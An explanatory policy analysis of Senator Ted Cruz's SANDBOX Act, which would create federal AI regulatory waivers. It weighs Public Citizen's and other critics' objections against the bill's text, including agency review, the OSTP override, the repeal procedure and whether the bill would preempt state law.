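# Public Citizen's opposition to Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

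## What the SANDBOX Act would do

The SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) is a United States Senate bill that would let companies using artificial intelligence apply for temporary exemptions from federal regulations. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it on 10 September 2025. Public Citizen, a nonprofit consumer advocacy organization that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, opposed it the same day. In the group's press release, *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*, J.B. Branch, then its Big Tech accountability advocate, called the bill a "reckless proposal" that would make public safety optional. Branch is now the group's Director of Federal AI Governance and Technology Policy, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

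A regulatory sandbox is a program that lets firms test products under relaxed rules for a limited time and under supervision. The SANDBOX Act would create one run by the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science and technology. The program could waive federal agency rules but not statutes. Agencies write these rules to carry out statutes passed by Congress. The rules also bind companies, but an agency can change them without a vote in Congress. The bill has no clause that preempts, or displaces, state AI laws, though some opponents think it would weaken them indirectly. The Senate had rejected a moratorium on enforcing those laws a few months earlier.

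Cruz says he wants to keep the United States ahead of China by letting AI developers test and launch products without "outdated or inflexible federal rules" in the way. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, presents the sandbox as a policy that President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed. The plan does endorse the general idea, but in its version, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would enable the sandboxes, and participants would commit to sharing data and results openly. Cruz's bill gives the central role to OSTP and does not require open sharing.

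### Who may apply, and for what

An applicant must fall under federal jurisdiction and have a business in the United States, or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing its agreement with the government. The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), as Cruz introduced it, makes eligible any product or service that "uses or contains, in whole or in part" an AI system, and any "development method", meaning a business model or production method, that uses one. A bank or trucking company with a single AI system in its operations could therefore apply, even if it doesn't develop AI.

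The OSTP Director could also apply for a waiver whenever the Director believes it would advance the development, deployment or use of AI in the United States. If the application succeeded, the Director would publish the waiver in the Federal Register, and any company could then ask to use it, provided it signed its own agreement. Such a waiver would be closer to an open exemption for an industry than a favor to one firm.

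The bill uses the term "covered provision" for what can be waived. It takes the core of the definition from Title 5 of the U.S. Code, where a rule is an agency statement of future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Title 5 makes narrow exceptions for rules that apply to particular parties (such as the approval of one company's rates or merger), rules about an agency's own management or staff, and procedural rules that do not substantially affect outsiders. The bill widens the definition to include guidance documents, bulletins and published answers to frequent questions, along with "any rule the adoption of which is expressly required by statute". So if Congress has ordered an agency to write a safety rule, a company could obtain a waiver of that rule, though the order itself would stay in force.

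In *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Kraus (2026) identifies some rules that companies might target, drawing on answers to an OSTP request for information about federal rules that hinder AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted to loosen the requirement that lenders explain why they turned down a credit application, since some AI models are hard to explain. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked the Federal Reserve to keep generative AI outside its 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of quantitative models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed to transport regulations that assume a human operator. A company could ask for relief from several rules at once. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the bill, found no apparent limit on how many provisions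 one application may cover, and the bill's text contains none.

For each rule, the applicant must explain why it needs the waiver and for how long. It must then describe the reasonably foreseeable risks, how it would reduce them, and why the benefits outweigh them. The bill names three kinds of risk, and the definitions matter a good deal:

- A health and safety risk is one likely to cause bodily harm, death or a substantial adverse effect on someone's health.
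- A risk of economic damage is one likely to cause "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer".
- A risk of unfair or deceptive trade practices is defined by reference to the Federal Trade Commission Act and two of the commission's policy statements from the early 1980s.

The second definition is narrow. It covers a driverless truck hitting a parked car but seems not to cover a pricing system that overcharges a customer, which would count only as an unfair or deceptive practice, if at all. The list of benefits is broader. An applicant may cite consumer benefits, jobs, economic opportunities, AI innovation or the "operational efficiency" of its own business. Because the list uses "or", any one of these is enough.

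### Agency review, silence and appeal

The Director has 14 days to send a complete application to every agency with authority over a rule on the list. Each agency decides only on its own rules, so an application can succeed in part. Each agency must seek input from "the private sector and technical experts" and weigh the benefits against the risks. The bill does not require agencies to consult consumer groups or invite public comment on an individual application. The Director must, however, take public comment on the general review criteria when setting up the program.

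Within 90 days of receiving its copy, the agency must approve or deny the request and send the Director a written record. It may ask for one 30-day extension. If it denies the request, it must also explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and why it could not approve part of the application or have it revised. If the agency would approve a safer version, it recommends changes. The applicant then has 60 days to make them, and the agency has up to 60 more for an expedited review.

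If an agency misses its deadline, the Director "shall presume" that it does not object and "may proceed with the application". A waiver still requires the Director to act and the company to sign an agreement. That agreement must contain terms to reduce the risks that the agency described in its record, but an agency that did not respond has produced no record, and the bill does not provide another list of risks to use instead.

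If an agency refuses a company's application, the company may appeal to the OSTP Director, who has 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses the concerns" the agency raised. If the Director decides that it does, the Director approves the application over the agency's objection. When an agency refuses the Director's own application, the Director prepares a statement in reply and then, as Kraus points out, also rules on it.

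No waiver takes effect until the applicant has signed a written agreement with both the Director and the head of the agency. The agreement sets out which rules the government is waiving or modifying and what the applicant must do about the risks. Requiring the agency head's signature could in principle give an overruled agency some leverage, because the bill has no procedure for a head who declines to sign. The drafters seem unlikely to have intended a second veto, and a court might not read the requirement as one.

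### A worked timeline

Suppose the program is running and Northline, an invented company with driverless delivery trucks, wants a waiver of a federal transport rule written for vehicles with human drivers. It files a complete application on 2 January 2029. Everyone uses the full time allowed, the agency refuses the waiver, and Northline appeals the same day.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date | Days since filing |
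|---|---|---|---|
| Director sends the application to the agency | 14 days | 16 January 2029 | 14 |
| Agency refuses; Northline appeals | 90 days | 16 April 2029 | 104 |
| Director grants the appeal | 60 days | 15 June 2029 | 164 |
| Director delivers the written agreement | 45 days | 30 July 2029 | 209 |

The 30-day extension moves the last date to 29 August, or 239 days in total. If the agency had approved the application at the first attempt, Northline would have had its agreement by 31 May, after 149 days. The slowest route, through recommended changes and expedited review, takes up to 269 days.

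The final step in the table applies the 45-day limit to an application granted on appeal, which is most likely correct, though the bill's wording leaves some doubt. The limit covers applications granted "under subsection (d)(4)", the subsection on agency decisions, whereas the Director's power to approve an appeal is in subsection (g). But the sentence that creates the written agreement also covers a Director who, "upon an appeal under subsection (g)", grants an application "under subsection (d)(4)". The drafters evidently treated a win on appeal as a (d)(4) grant, so the limit most likely applies to Northline and the total of 209 is right.

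These are upper limits. The bill sets no consequence if the Director is late in forwarding an application or deciding an appeal. If the Director fails to provide an agreement, the company can go to court. The outcome changes automatically only when the agency misses its deadline.

### From two years to ten

A waiver lasts two years, and its holder may request up to four two-year renewals, for a maximum of ten years. If Northline signed on 30 July 2029 and renewed every time, it could operate without the rule until 30 July 2039.

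Renewal is close to a right. The Director "shall grant" it unless the company has broken its agreement and cannot fix the breach, or relevant circumstances have materially changed and the company must therefore file a new or amended application. The agency that wrote the rule has no formal role in the decision, and the company does not have to show again that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The Director would have to establish the program within a year of the bill becoming law, and the program would end 12 years after it was established. Presumably the waivers would end with it, in which case only companies that obtained one in the first two years could keep it for the full ten years.

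### Safeguards

Cruz told a Senate hearing on the day he introduced the bill that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass". His prepared remarks, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, include the assurance that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI". This is true of conduct that a statute, contract law or negligence law forbids, but not of conduct that only the waived rule forbids. As long as the company keeps to its agreement, the government may not bring civil or criminal enforcement under that rule, fine the company for breaking it or suspend a license over it.

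In exchange for the waiver, the company must report to the Director and the relevant agency, though not to the public, within 72 hours of any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or amounts to an unfair or deceptive practice. It must also keep records for the Director to inspect and file progress reports, the first 40 days after the waiver begins. The Director reports to Congress each year on the waivers granted, the number of consumers affected and any harm to the public.

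The company would have to inform consumers through a website or "similar public means". It would have to disclose that it takes part in the program and that the product is a temporary demonstration. Where applicable, it would also have to disclose that the product is being tested, may not work as intended and may expose consumers to the risks in the agency's record. The notice would have to state that the company remains liable for loss or damage and tell consumers where to complain. Northline could meet this duty with a web page, but a pedestrian crossing in front of one of its trucks would probably never have seen it.

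If a company breaks its agreement, the Director must give it 30 days to correct the problem and can add further 30-day periods. After that, the Director "may" revoke the waiver. The bill lists no other ground for revocation. A company that kept to its agreement could apparently keep its waiver for the full two years even if its product turned out to be more dangerous than expected. The renewal clause on changed circumstances might then prevent an extension. The bill gives no power to suspend a waiver in an emergency, and the agency cannot revoke one on its own.

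A waiver could not remove consumers' right to sue for actual damages, meaning compensation for a loss they have suffered, or for an equitable remedy, such as an order to stop doing something. This protection is substantial, but the wording does not mention punitive damages or the fixed sums that some statutes award without proof of loss. It also preserves only existing rights, so if the government alone can enforce a rule, nobody could enforce it during a waiver.

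### The special message and the fast track to repeal

The bill could also lead to permanent changes. Every year, around the start of May, the Director would send Congress a "special message" listing rules to amend or repeal. The provision's opening sentence describes these as rules that companies have shown they can operate safely without, but the detailed contents are broader. They include any covered provision that the Director thinks Congress should repeal "for any reason", with a brief rationale, and every rule for which an agency has denied a waiver, with an explanation of why Congress should amend or repeal it.

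It is unclear how far the opening sentence would limit which rules can be listed. A resolution qualifies for special treatment in Congress only if it covers rules identified under that sentence, so a member could object that a rule never tested in the sandbox does not belong on the list. But the phrase "for any reason" is hard to explain if the drafters wanted to list only tested rules.

Once the message arrives, any member of either chamber may introduce a joint resolution to carry out some or all of its recommendations. Committees have 10 legislative days to consider the resolution before it automatically leaves them. In the House, members then debate it for two hours and vote.

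The Senate procedure is less complete. Most bills there face at least two possible filibusters, one on the motion to take up the bill and another on the bill itself (Congressional Research Service, 2014). The SANDBOX Act removes the first by making the motion to proceed "not debatable", but it doesn't limit Senate debate on the resolution that follows or bar amendments to it. The Congressional Review Act, the 1996 law that lets Congress overturn recent agency rules, does both, with a 10-hour cap on Senate debate (U.S. Code, *Title 5*).

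Kraus's claim that the recommendations could become permanent by majority votes with "no filibusters" overstates the text as introduced. A simple majority could bring a resolution to the Senate floor, but the bill sets no limit on debate, so opponents could still force a 60-vote threshold for ending it under the ordinary rules. It is hard to tell whether the drafters left out a limit by accident or on purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast-Track” or Expedited Procedures* says that both happen, and warns that one missing element can allow delay. Delay would matter because a resolution keeps its special status only if Congress finishes with it within 60 legislative days of receiving the message.

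## Public Citizen's objections to the federal waivers

Public Citizen objected to the waivers in three documents. In its press release of 10 September 2025, it objected that companies could seek relief from any federal regulation affecting an AI product, that they would get it if the agency did not respond, and that the OSTP Director could overrule an agency's refusal. It also objected to the fast track for repealing rules, and it called the result "corporate immunity".

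On 9 December the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 groups that works on federal rulemaking, sent congressional leaders a letter opposing the bill. The letter's 81 signers include Public Citizen, the coalition itself, the United Steelworkers, the Consumer Federation of America, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the American Bird Conservancy.

The next day J.B. Branch testified for Public Citizen before the House Financial Services Committee. Branch (2025) also argued in *From Principles to Policy*, under the heading "The 'Sandbox' Misnomer", that Cruz's program is not a regulatory sandbox.

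### Which rules companies could escape

Branch told The American Prospect that sandboxes usually deal with "very specific niche regulations", while this bill could take in almost anything with a computer in it. That slightly overstates the bill's scope, because the bill borrows an existing federal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and plenty of software does none of these. But an applicant needs only one such system and does not have to show that the rule relates to the AI. The maker of a smart refrigerator could ask for relief from a rule about refrigerants, though the agency would have good grounds to refuse.

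Supporters see the breadth as a strength. Meta, in an endorsement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, praised a "broad scope" that would help many kinds of business and research. Critics still object to it a year later. In September 2026, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner described the bill as an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

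The bill allows waivers of rules but not of statutes, a distinction some critics miss. In the December letter, the groups claim that the bill could arguably apply to "any law or regulation" that binds an AI company. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, who wrote the American Prospect article, suggested that Elon Musk's company xAI could get a waiver for its data centers from one statute, the Clean Air Act. Gyauch-Lewis also imagined the developer of a hiring tool getting a waiver from another, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work.

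How reassuring that is depends on how Congress wrote the statute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons, so a lender with a waiver of the matching regulation would still owe them one. The sandbox might therefore not deliver the relief that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), however, forbids websites to collect children's data in ways that violate the Federal Trade Commission's regulations, so a waiver of those regulations would remove most of what the act prohibits. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, warned on the day the bill was introduced that it could negate COPPA. That warning is much better founded than the one about Title VII. The Clean Air Act falls somewhere in between, since it contains some requirements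 itself but leaves many emission limits to agency rules.

### When an agency does not answer

According to Public Citizen's press release, the bill would "automatically grant" a waiver if an agency did not act within 90 days. Branch repeated the point in testimony in December. The text published by the U.S. Senate is weaker. If an agency is silent, the Director presumes that it does not object and "may proceed," but does not have to. By contrast, Branch testified that a House financial services bill, which Branch also criticized, would turn a regulator's continued silence into approval by operation of law.

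In practice the difference may be small, because a Director who wants the program to grow has little reason to block an application that no agency has opposed. The workload also favors applicants, since staying silent takes no work and a refusal requires a written record with detailed reasons.

Gyauch-Lewis warned that companies could flood agencies with thousands of applications after the Trump administration's staff cuts. The bill sets no limit on the number of applications and charges no fee. If an agency received 100 applications in the same week and had ten reviewers who each needed 30 days per decision, they would finish 30 by the 90-day deadline. If the Director allowed a 30-day extension on every remaining application, they would finish 40 in total, and the other 60 would go forward unopposed.

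A flood of applications is far from certain. *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (Nabil, 2025), a paper for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which generally favors lower taxes and lighter regulation, reports that most state sandboxes for financial technology have struggled to attract applicants. A federal program covering every industry would presumably draw more interest, but nobody knows how much. Even an overloaded agency could probably prevent the presumption by issuing a brief refusal, because the presumption arises only if the agency submits no record. However, a brief refusal would be easier for the company to answer on appeal.

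Supporters do not really dispute that the bill shifts the work. The Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes emerging technologies, praised it because it "flips the burden onto regulators". One argument for the shift is that an agency does not suffer when it delays acting on an application. But a deadline could also work without the presumption if, for instance, the bill let the company ask a court to order a decision.

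### The Director's override and the charge of favoritism

Public Citizen is right that the Director could overrule any agency. The bill's definition of an agency is wide enough to include independent commissions, so the Tech Oversight Project was also right that OSTP could overrule the Federal Trade Commission. Nabil, who supports sandboxes in principle, shares this objection. OSTP is not a regulator, and Nabil argues that it lacks enforcement powers and the specialist knowledge of bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

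The Tech Oversight Project predicted that the administration would "pick winners and losers", with one set of rules for technology executives who donate to President Trump and another for start-ups. In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, Goodwin (2025) similarly argued that the bill is part of a wider pattern in which the administration grants exemptions firm by firm. Goodwin is the policy director of the Center for Progressive Reform, which signed the December letter. Gyauch-Lewis pointed out that the OSTP Director, Michael Kratsios, worked for the investor Peter Thiel before joining the first Trump administration.

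These arguments are about the opportunity and motive for favoritism, since the program does not exist and has no record to examine. The bill offers some protection by requiring the Director to give Congress, every year, the name of each company that received a waiver and all the application materials. That is more openness than Goodwin's phrase "little transparency" suggests. Waivers that the Director obtains would also be open to start-ups. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, endorsed Cruz's plan.

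The bill's omissions are at least as important. Nabil notes that most state laws on financial technology sandboxes set entry requirements for firms and products, while Cruz's bill has no clear criteria for choosing among applicants. The bill also omits the Director's rulings on appeals from its list of decisions that count as final for a court challenge. A court might well treat those rulings as final anyway under ordinary administrative law, but the omission is odd because they are the decisions that would most need a check. Congress would learn of a waiver only after the Director had granted it.

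### "Corporate immunity"

The phrase appears in the title of the September press release. In December, Branch went further and called the bill "blanket corporate immunity". Cruz answered that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass". Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) presented that line alongside Public Citizen's complaint that the bill treats Americans as test subjects.

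"Blanket" is the wrong word for the waivers, because each covers only the rules it names and consumers could still sue. In *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, the law firm Steptoe better describes the program as a government-wide scheme of "enforcement discretion". For the named rules, though, the protection from government penalties is nearly complete.

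The preserved lawsuits would fill only part of that gap. COPPA gives parents no right to sue, so the clause would have nothing to preserve. The clause also protects the rights "of a consumer", which may leave out people who never bought the product. A family living beside a data center could presumably still sue for nuisance or negligence, because the bill leaves other law untouched. But if the government had waived an emissions rule, the family probably could not enforce it through the "citizen suits" that some environmental statutes allow. Negligence claims might also become harder, because injured people often cite a broken safety rule as evidence of carelessness, and a company with a waiver could reply that the rule did not apply to it.

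In the letter, the groups also object that consumers would get little more than a notice on a website and an office to complain to. They describe the notice fairly but overlook the risk-reduction terms in the written agreement, which could be strict or weak depending on who negotiates them.

### From temporary waiver to permanent repeal

Public Citizen warned in September that the bill would pressure Congress to roll back safeguards permanently. The groups behind the letter likewise objected to repeal with "limited information" and limited debate. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, likes the bill for much the same reason. It expects a list of "every dumb rule standing in the way" and compares the procedure to rescissions, in which a president asks Congress to cancel spending it has already approved.

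The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, makes a more careful case, likening the sandbox to clinical trials that would show which regulations protect people and which merely get in the way. The idea is attractive, but the bill doesn't require a comparison group or a measure of success chosen in advance, both of which a clinical trial has. It does require companies to report incidents, unexpected risks and benefits, but they write those reports themselves. The phrase "for any reason" also suggests that the Director could recommend repealing rules that the sandbox never tested.

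Nabil has the opposite worry. He considers an annual message and a vote in Congress "too infrequent and politically cumbersome" to turn lessons from the sandbox into better rules, and would rather have agencies review the evidence regularly and revise their own regulations. Both criticisms can be right, because the procedure might be quick enough for a repeal that a congressional majority already wants but too cumbersome for the small corrections that a good experiment tends to suggest.

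### Whether the program is a sandbox

Branch's testimony defines true sandboxes as "narrow, temporary, and tightly supervised" programs that generate evidence before wider deployment. This definition is weakly sourced, since its footnote cites a 2018 opinion article about financial technology. But Nabil, who has written about sandboxes at length and wants more of them, uses nearly the same definition.

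The best-known example fits it. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016 and runs it itself. Even the Senate Commerce Committee, in announcing Cruz's bill, called the British program "narrowly tailored". Most sandboxes of this type limit testing to between six months and two years, according to research by the law professor Hilary Allen that Nabil cites. Cruz's first waiver period is at the top of that range, and the ten-year maximum is five times as long. (Nabil gives the maximum as twelve years, but that is the life of the program.)

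In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services, which let firms owned by non-lawyers do work such as completing immigration forms. That program was narrow, and the body that regulates lawyers ran it. But a year later the state created a sandbox for all industries, so there is at least one exception to Branch's rule that sandboxes cover only niche regulations. Utah also has a sandbox for AI. Under the state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as passed in 2024, relief lasts 12 months and can be extended once for another 12.

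Texas offers perhaps the closest comparison, since its sandbox is for AI and a central office administers it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, allows tests of up to 36 months, which the state may extend for good cause. A company needs approval from both the Department of Information Resources and the agency that regulates its business. Under Cruz's bill, the agency decides first, but the central office can overrule it. Branch's criticism is therefore largely correct about length and who decides, but less so about scope.

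The results of earlier programs are hard to judge, because the available figures mostly count participants:

- The British sandbox had admitted more than 100 firms by late 2021, and Hong Kong's had accepted over 200.
- Utah's legal sandbox took in 31 firms within a year.
- At least ten American states set up sandboxes for financial technology. Arizona's had admitted 11 firms and Hawaii's 16 by November 2021, and these were the successes. Several others had admitted none.

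These numbers show that firms will use a well-run sandbox, but they do not measure whether customers were harmed or whether regulators wrote better rules afterwards. Nabil wrote in October 2025 that the success of the newer state AI programs "remains to be seen".

Nabil would keep the idea of a sandbox but redesign the program. Its stated purpose would be learning and reform, rather than the jobs, economic opportunities and innovation cited in Cruz's bill. Different regulators would run separate sandboxes, with the FDA, for example, handling medical devices. Waivers would be narrow and last one or two years, selection criteria would be public, and regulators would use what they learned to make changes for every firm in the market. This would meet most of Public Citizen's objections. Branch, however, urged Congress to reject "deregulatory sandboxes" and did not propose an improved version.

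### Record valuations and the cost of old rules

In its press release, Public Citizen also disputes the need for the bill. Branch called complaints that regulation holds AI companies back "simply not true" and said "the record company valuations show it".

The valuations are evidence against the claim that federal rules are stifling the AI industry as a whole, but they cannot show that no rule blocks a useful product. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, possibly including gains from deregulation, and gives no information about products that never reached the market. The valuations may also cover the wrong companies, since Steptoe expects the program to help organizations that want to use AI in highly regulated industries. A hospital or trucking firm could face serious obstacles while the developers of AI models prosper.

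Branch's own testimony weakens the argument further. Three months after citing valuations as proof, Branch told the House committee that they "dramatically exceed" anything revenue could plausibly justify and might be a bubble. If so, they are poor evidence about regulation.

The evidence that regulation delays AI products is not strong either. Kraus cites a 2025 survey in which 44 percent of small American technology businesses developing AI said government regulation had delayed their products, compared with 59 percent in Europe. A trade association commissioned the survey, the companies reported their own delays, and the figures do not separate federal rules from state ones.

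The case for waivers is stronger for individual rules. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* supports sandboxes as a way to change policy where existing rules might constrain new uses of AI. Trucking has a clear example. A federal regulation requires the driver of a stopped truck to place warning devices, such as reflective triangles, on the road. A truck without a driver cannot do this, however safely it drives. Other motorists still need to see the truck, but flashing lights on the cab might work just as well.

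For a case like this, changing the rule makes more sense than waiving it, and the bill allows both. The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* says the FDA could write a temporary rule for a single product, and that this would be politically easier than revising the rules for a whole industry. Kraus similarly says driverless cars arguably need new standards rather than none, and suggests it may be a mistake for the bill not to encourage modifying rules over repealing them.

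## Whether the bill would override state AI laws

A waiver under the SANDBOX Act would lift a federal rule, often leaving state law as the main protection against harm. When Cruz introduced the bill, Public Citizen did not object that it would weaken state law, but by December the group was telling Congress that the bill would preempt state protections.

### How the claim grew

Public Citizen's press release of 10 September 2025 does not mention state law. The group also sent a written statement, *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025), to a Senate hearing held that day on President Trump's AI Action Plan. It accused the plan of "flirting with back-door preemption" by suggesting that federal money be withheld from states with "burdensome" AI laws. The statement does not name the SANDBOX Act.

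Public Citizen had already used almost the same phrase that summer, when it criticized the proposed moratorium as "backdoor preemption" because it would have made states choose between their AI laws and broadband funding. The criticism appears in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a list published by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. Public Citizen does not seem to have applied the phrase to the SANDBOX Act.

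Soon after Cruz introduced the bill, Branch predicted in an interview with The American Prospect that companies with a federal waiver "will argue that the state law is not applicable". The prediction leaves open whether a judge would agree.

The December statements went further. In their letter of 9 December, the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards and its allies called the bill "a moratorium by another name". The letter never mentions state law. Most readers would think of the moratorium on state laws, but the signers may have meant only that the bill would free companies from federal rules for years. The next day Branch testified that the bill would waive federal law "while simultaneously preempting state protections". The footnote to this claim cites the whole bill rather than a specific section.

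Other opponents differ on whether the bill would override state laws. The AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* lists the SANDBOX Act among bills that "function as a moratorium" by blocking state laws. A coalition letter published by Friends of the Earth names the bill in a plea against weakening state or federal regulation, but describes it more narrowly, as a way around federal regulation. Kraus, who neither supports nor opposes the bill, writes that the program cannot rescind state laws.

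### What the text does to state law

Kraus is right about the text. The Director could waive only the rules of federal agencies, because the bill borrows a definition of "agency" that covers only authorities of the United States government. The version published by the U.S. Senate also says the program should not "affect any other provision of law that is not included in a waiver". A waiver cannot include a state law, so state laws would stay in force.

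The bill also assumes that companies will still need permission from states. The Director would have to share information with similar state programs, coordinate reviews where jurisdictions overlap, and accept joint applications for projects "benefitting from both Federal and State regulatory relief". If a federal waiver displaced a state's law, a company would have no reason to ask that state for relief.

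However, federal law can displace state law without saying so, and Branch's September prediction depends on this. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. In conflict preemption, a court finds that a state law conflicts with a federal one, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law would be an obstacle to what Congress or a federal agency was trying to achieve. A waiver permits a company to do something but does not require it, so the company could obey both governments by following the state's rule. It would therefore have to rely on the obstacle argument.

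The best precedent for preemption is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier was seriously injured when she crashed a 1987 Honda that had no airbag, and she sued Honda under local law for not fitting one. Federal rules at the time required carmakers to put airbags or other passive restraints in only some of their cars. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Honda because the Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen to phase in a mix of devices, and a legal duty to fit airbags would have defeated that plan. The vehicle safety statute had a clause preserving common-law claims, but the Court held that the clause did not rule out conflict preemption. The protective clauses in Cruz's bill might not rule it out either.

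A company could similarly argue that Congress created the sandbox to "incentivize" AI products, that federal officials weighed the risks of its product, and that a state ban would ruin an experiment they had approved.

The state would respond by citing *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and the propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker for not fitting a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied guards and decided in 1990 not to require them. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this decision did not block a claim under state law, because a federal agency's choice not to impose a requirement does not by itself forbid states to impose one.

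A waiver looks much more like the Coast Guard's decision than like the airbag plan in *Geier*. It suspends federal enforcement for one company and does not set a national policy on which products people should use. A modified rule would be closer to *Geier*, since the government would have replaced one requirement with another and might have had reasons to reject the state's version. Even then, the company would need to show that the flexibility was important to the federal purpose. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a lawsuit over a type of seat belt even though federal rules let carmakers choose the type, because giving them that choice was not a significant objective of the rules.

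In all three cases the Court ruled as the federal government had argued. The government's view does not bind a court, but it could influence one. An OSTP Director who disliked state AI laws could state in a company's agreement that uniform national testing was essential.

Branch's September prediction therefore seems sound, while the December testimony overstates what the bill does. Companies would probably argue that a waiver overrides state law, but they would probably lose in most cases. The argument could still help them, because defending a law takes time and money that a small attorney general's office may not have.

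A waiver could also weaken state protection in ways that Branch did not mention:

- Some older federal statutes already limit state law. Under the vehicle safety statute, a state may regulate the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only with a standard identical to the federal one. If Northline, the invented trucking company, obtained a waiver of a federal standard on mirrors, a state could not respond by writing a different standard for driverless trucks.
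- Some state consumer protection acts, including Illinois's, exempt conduct that federal regulators have specifically authorized. A company might claim that its waiver counts as authorization.

### A therapy chatbot with a federal waiver

In its hearing statement, Public Citizen pointed out that Utah and Nevada have laws protecting people who use AI mental health tools from unsafe designs and misleading claims. Suppose another state goes further and bans AI therapy unless a licensed professional supervises it. Stillwater, an invented company, wants to sell a chatbot there that treats anxiety. The FDA considers the chatbot a medical device, and Stillwater has a two-year waiver of an FDA rule on how device makers check and document their designs. The state threatens to fine the company, which replies that its waiver overrides the ban.

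A court would first look for a clause that expressly preempts state law, and the SANDBOX Act has none. The federal medical device statute restricts what states may require of a device. But states have long licensed health professionals, and a ban written as a licensing law would probably fall outside that restriction. Stillwater could also comply with both federal and state law by hiring licensed supervisors or staying out of the state.

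The remaining claim, that the ban obstructs a federal experiment, is weak on these facts because Stillwater can run its test elsewhere and the waived rule has little to do with who may provide therapy. If the state has its own sandbox, the company can file a joint application and ask for relief from the ban.

Stillwater's chances would improve if the government had modified the rule and the agreement required the company to collect data on unsupervised treatment in that state. The ban would then defeat a stated federal purpose, as in *Geier*. The company would still have to argue that the clause leaving other law unaffected does not protect the ban. Even if the ban were overridden, an injured patient should still be able to sue for negligence, because the bill preserves existing claims for actual damages.

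### The campaign against state AI laws

Branch also makes a political argument that does not depend on how courts would read the bill. The testimony describes the moratorium, an attempt to use the 2025 defense bill, and a draft executive order as an "intentional Republican strategy", and places the SANDBOX Act in the same "deregulatory playbook".

The moratorium began in the House as a nationwide provision with a narrow exemption for criminal laws, according to a report by the Center for American Progress (2025). Cruz introduced a nearly identical version in the Senate. He then tried to get it passed by tying it to a $42 billion broadband program, according to *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025). In late June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, shortened it from ten years to five and added exemptions for laws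 protecting groups such as children and artists. In *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025), Public Citizen called the new version a "Trojan horse" because another clause would still have blocked any law that put an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. Blackburn came out against it too, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

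Public Citizen's *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium* included a Kentucky law requiring the government to disclose when it uses AI in decisions that affect people's lives, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI impersonation. It also included a North Dakota law requiring a human to review AI decisions on whether a health insurer will authorize treatment in advance. Public Citizen was too confident in writing that the moratorium would void such laws. Tech Policy Press' *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* reported significant uncertainty among legal experts about which laws it would reach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also opposed the moratorium, rated the danger to individual laws from "likely" to "unlikely". A waiver under the SANDBOX Act would not void any of these laws.

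Cruz has been open about wanting to revive the moratorium, telling Politico in September that it was "not at all dead", as Built In reported. The policy framework he released with the SANDBOX Act has five "pillars". The sandbox is part of the first, on innovation and growth, and the third is to "Prevent a Patchwork of Burdensome AI Regulation". Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* noted that the third pillar would likely preempt state laws, but Cruz did not describe the federal standard that would replace them.

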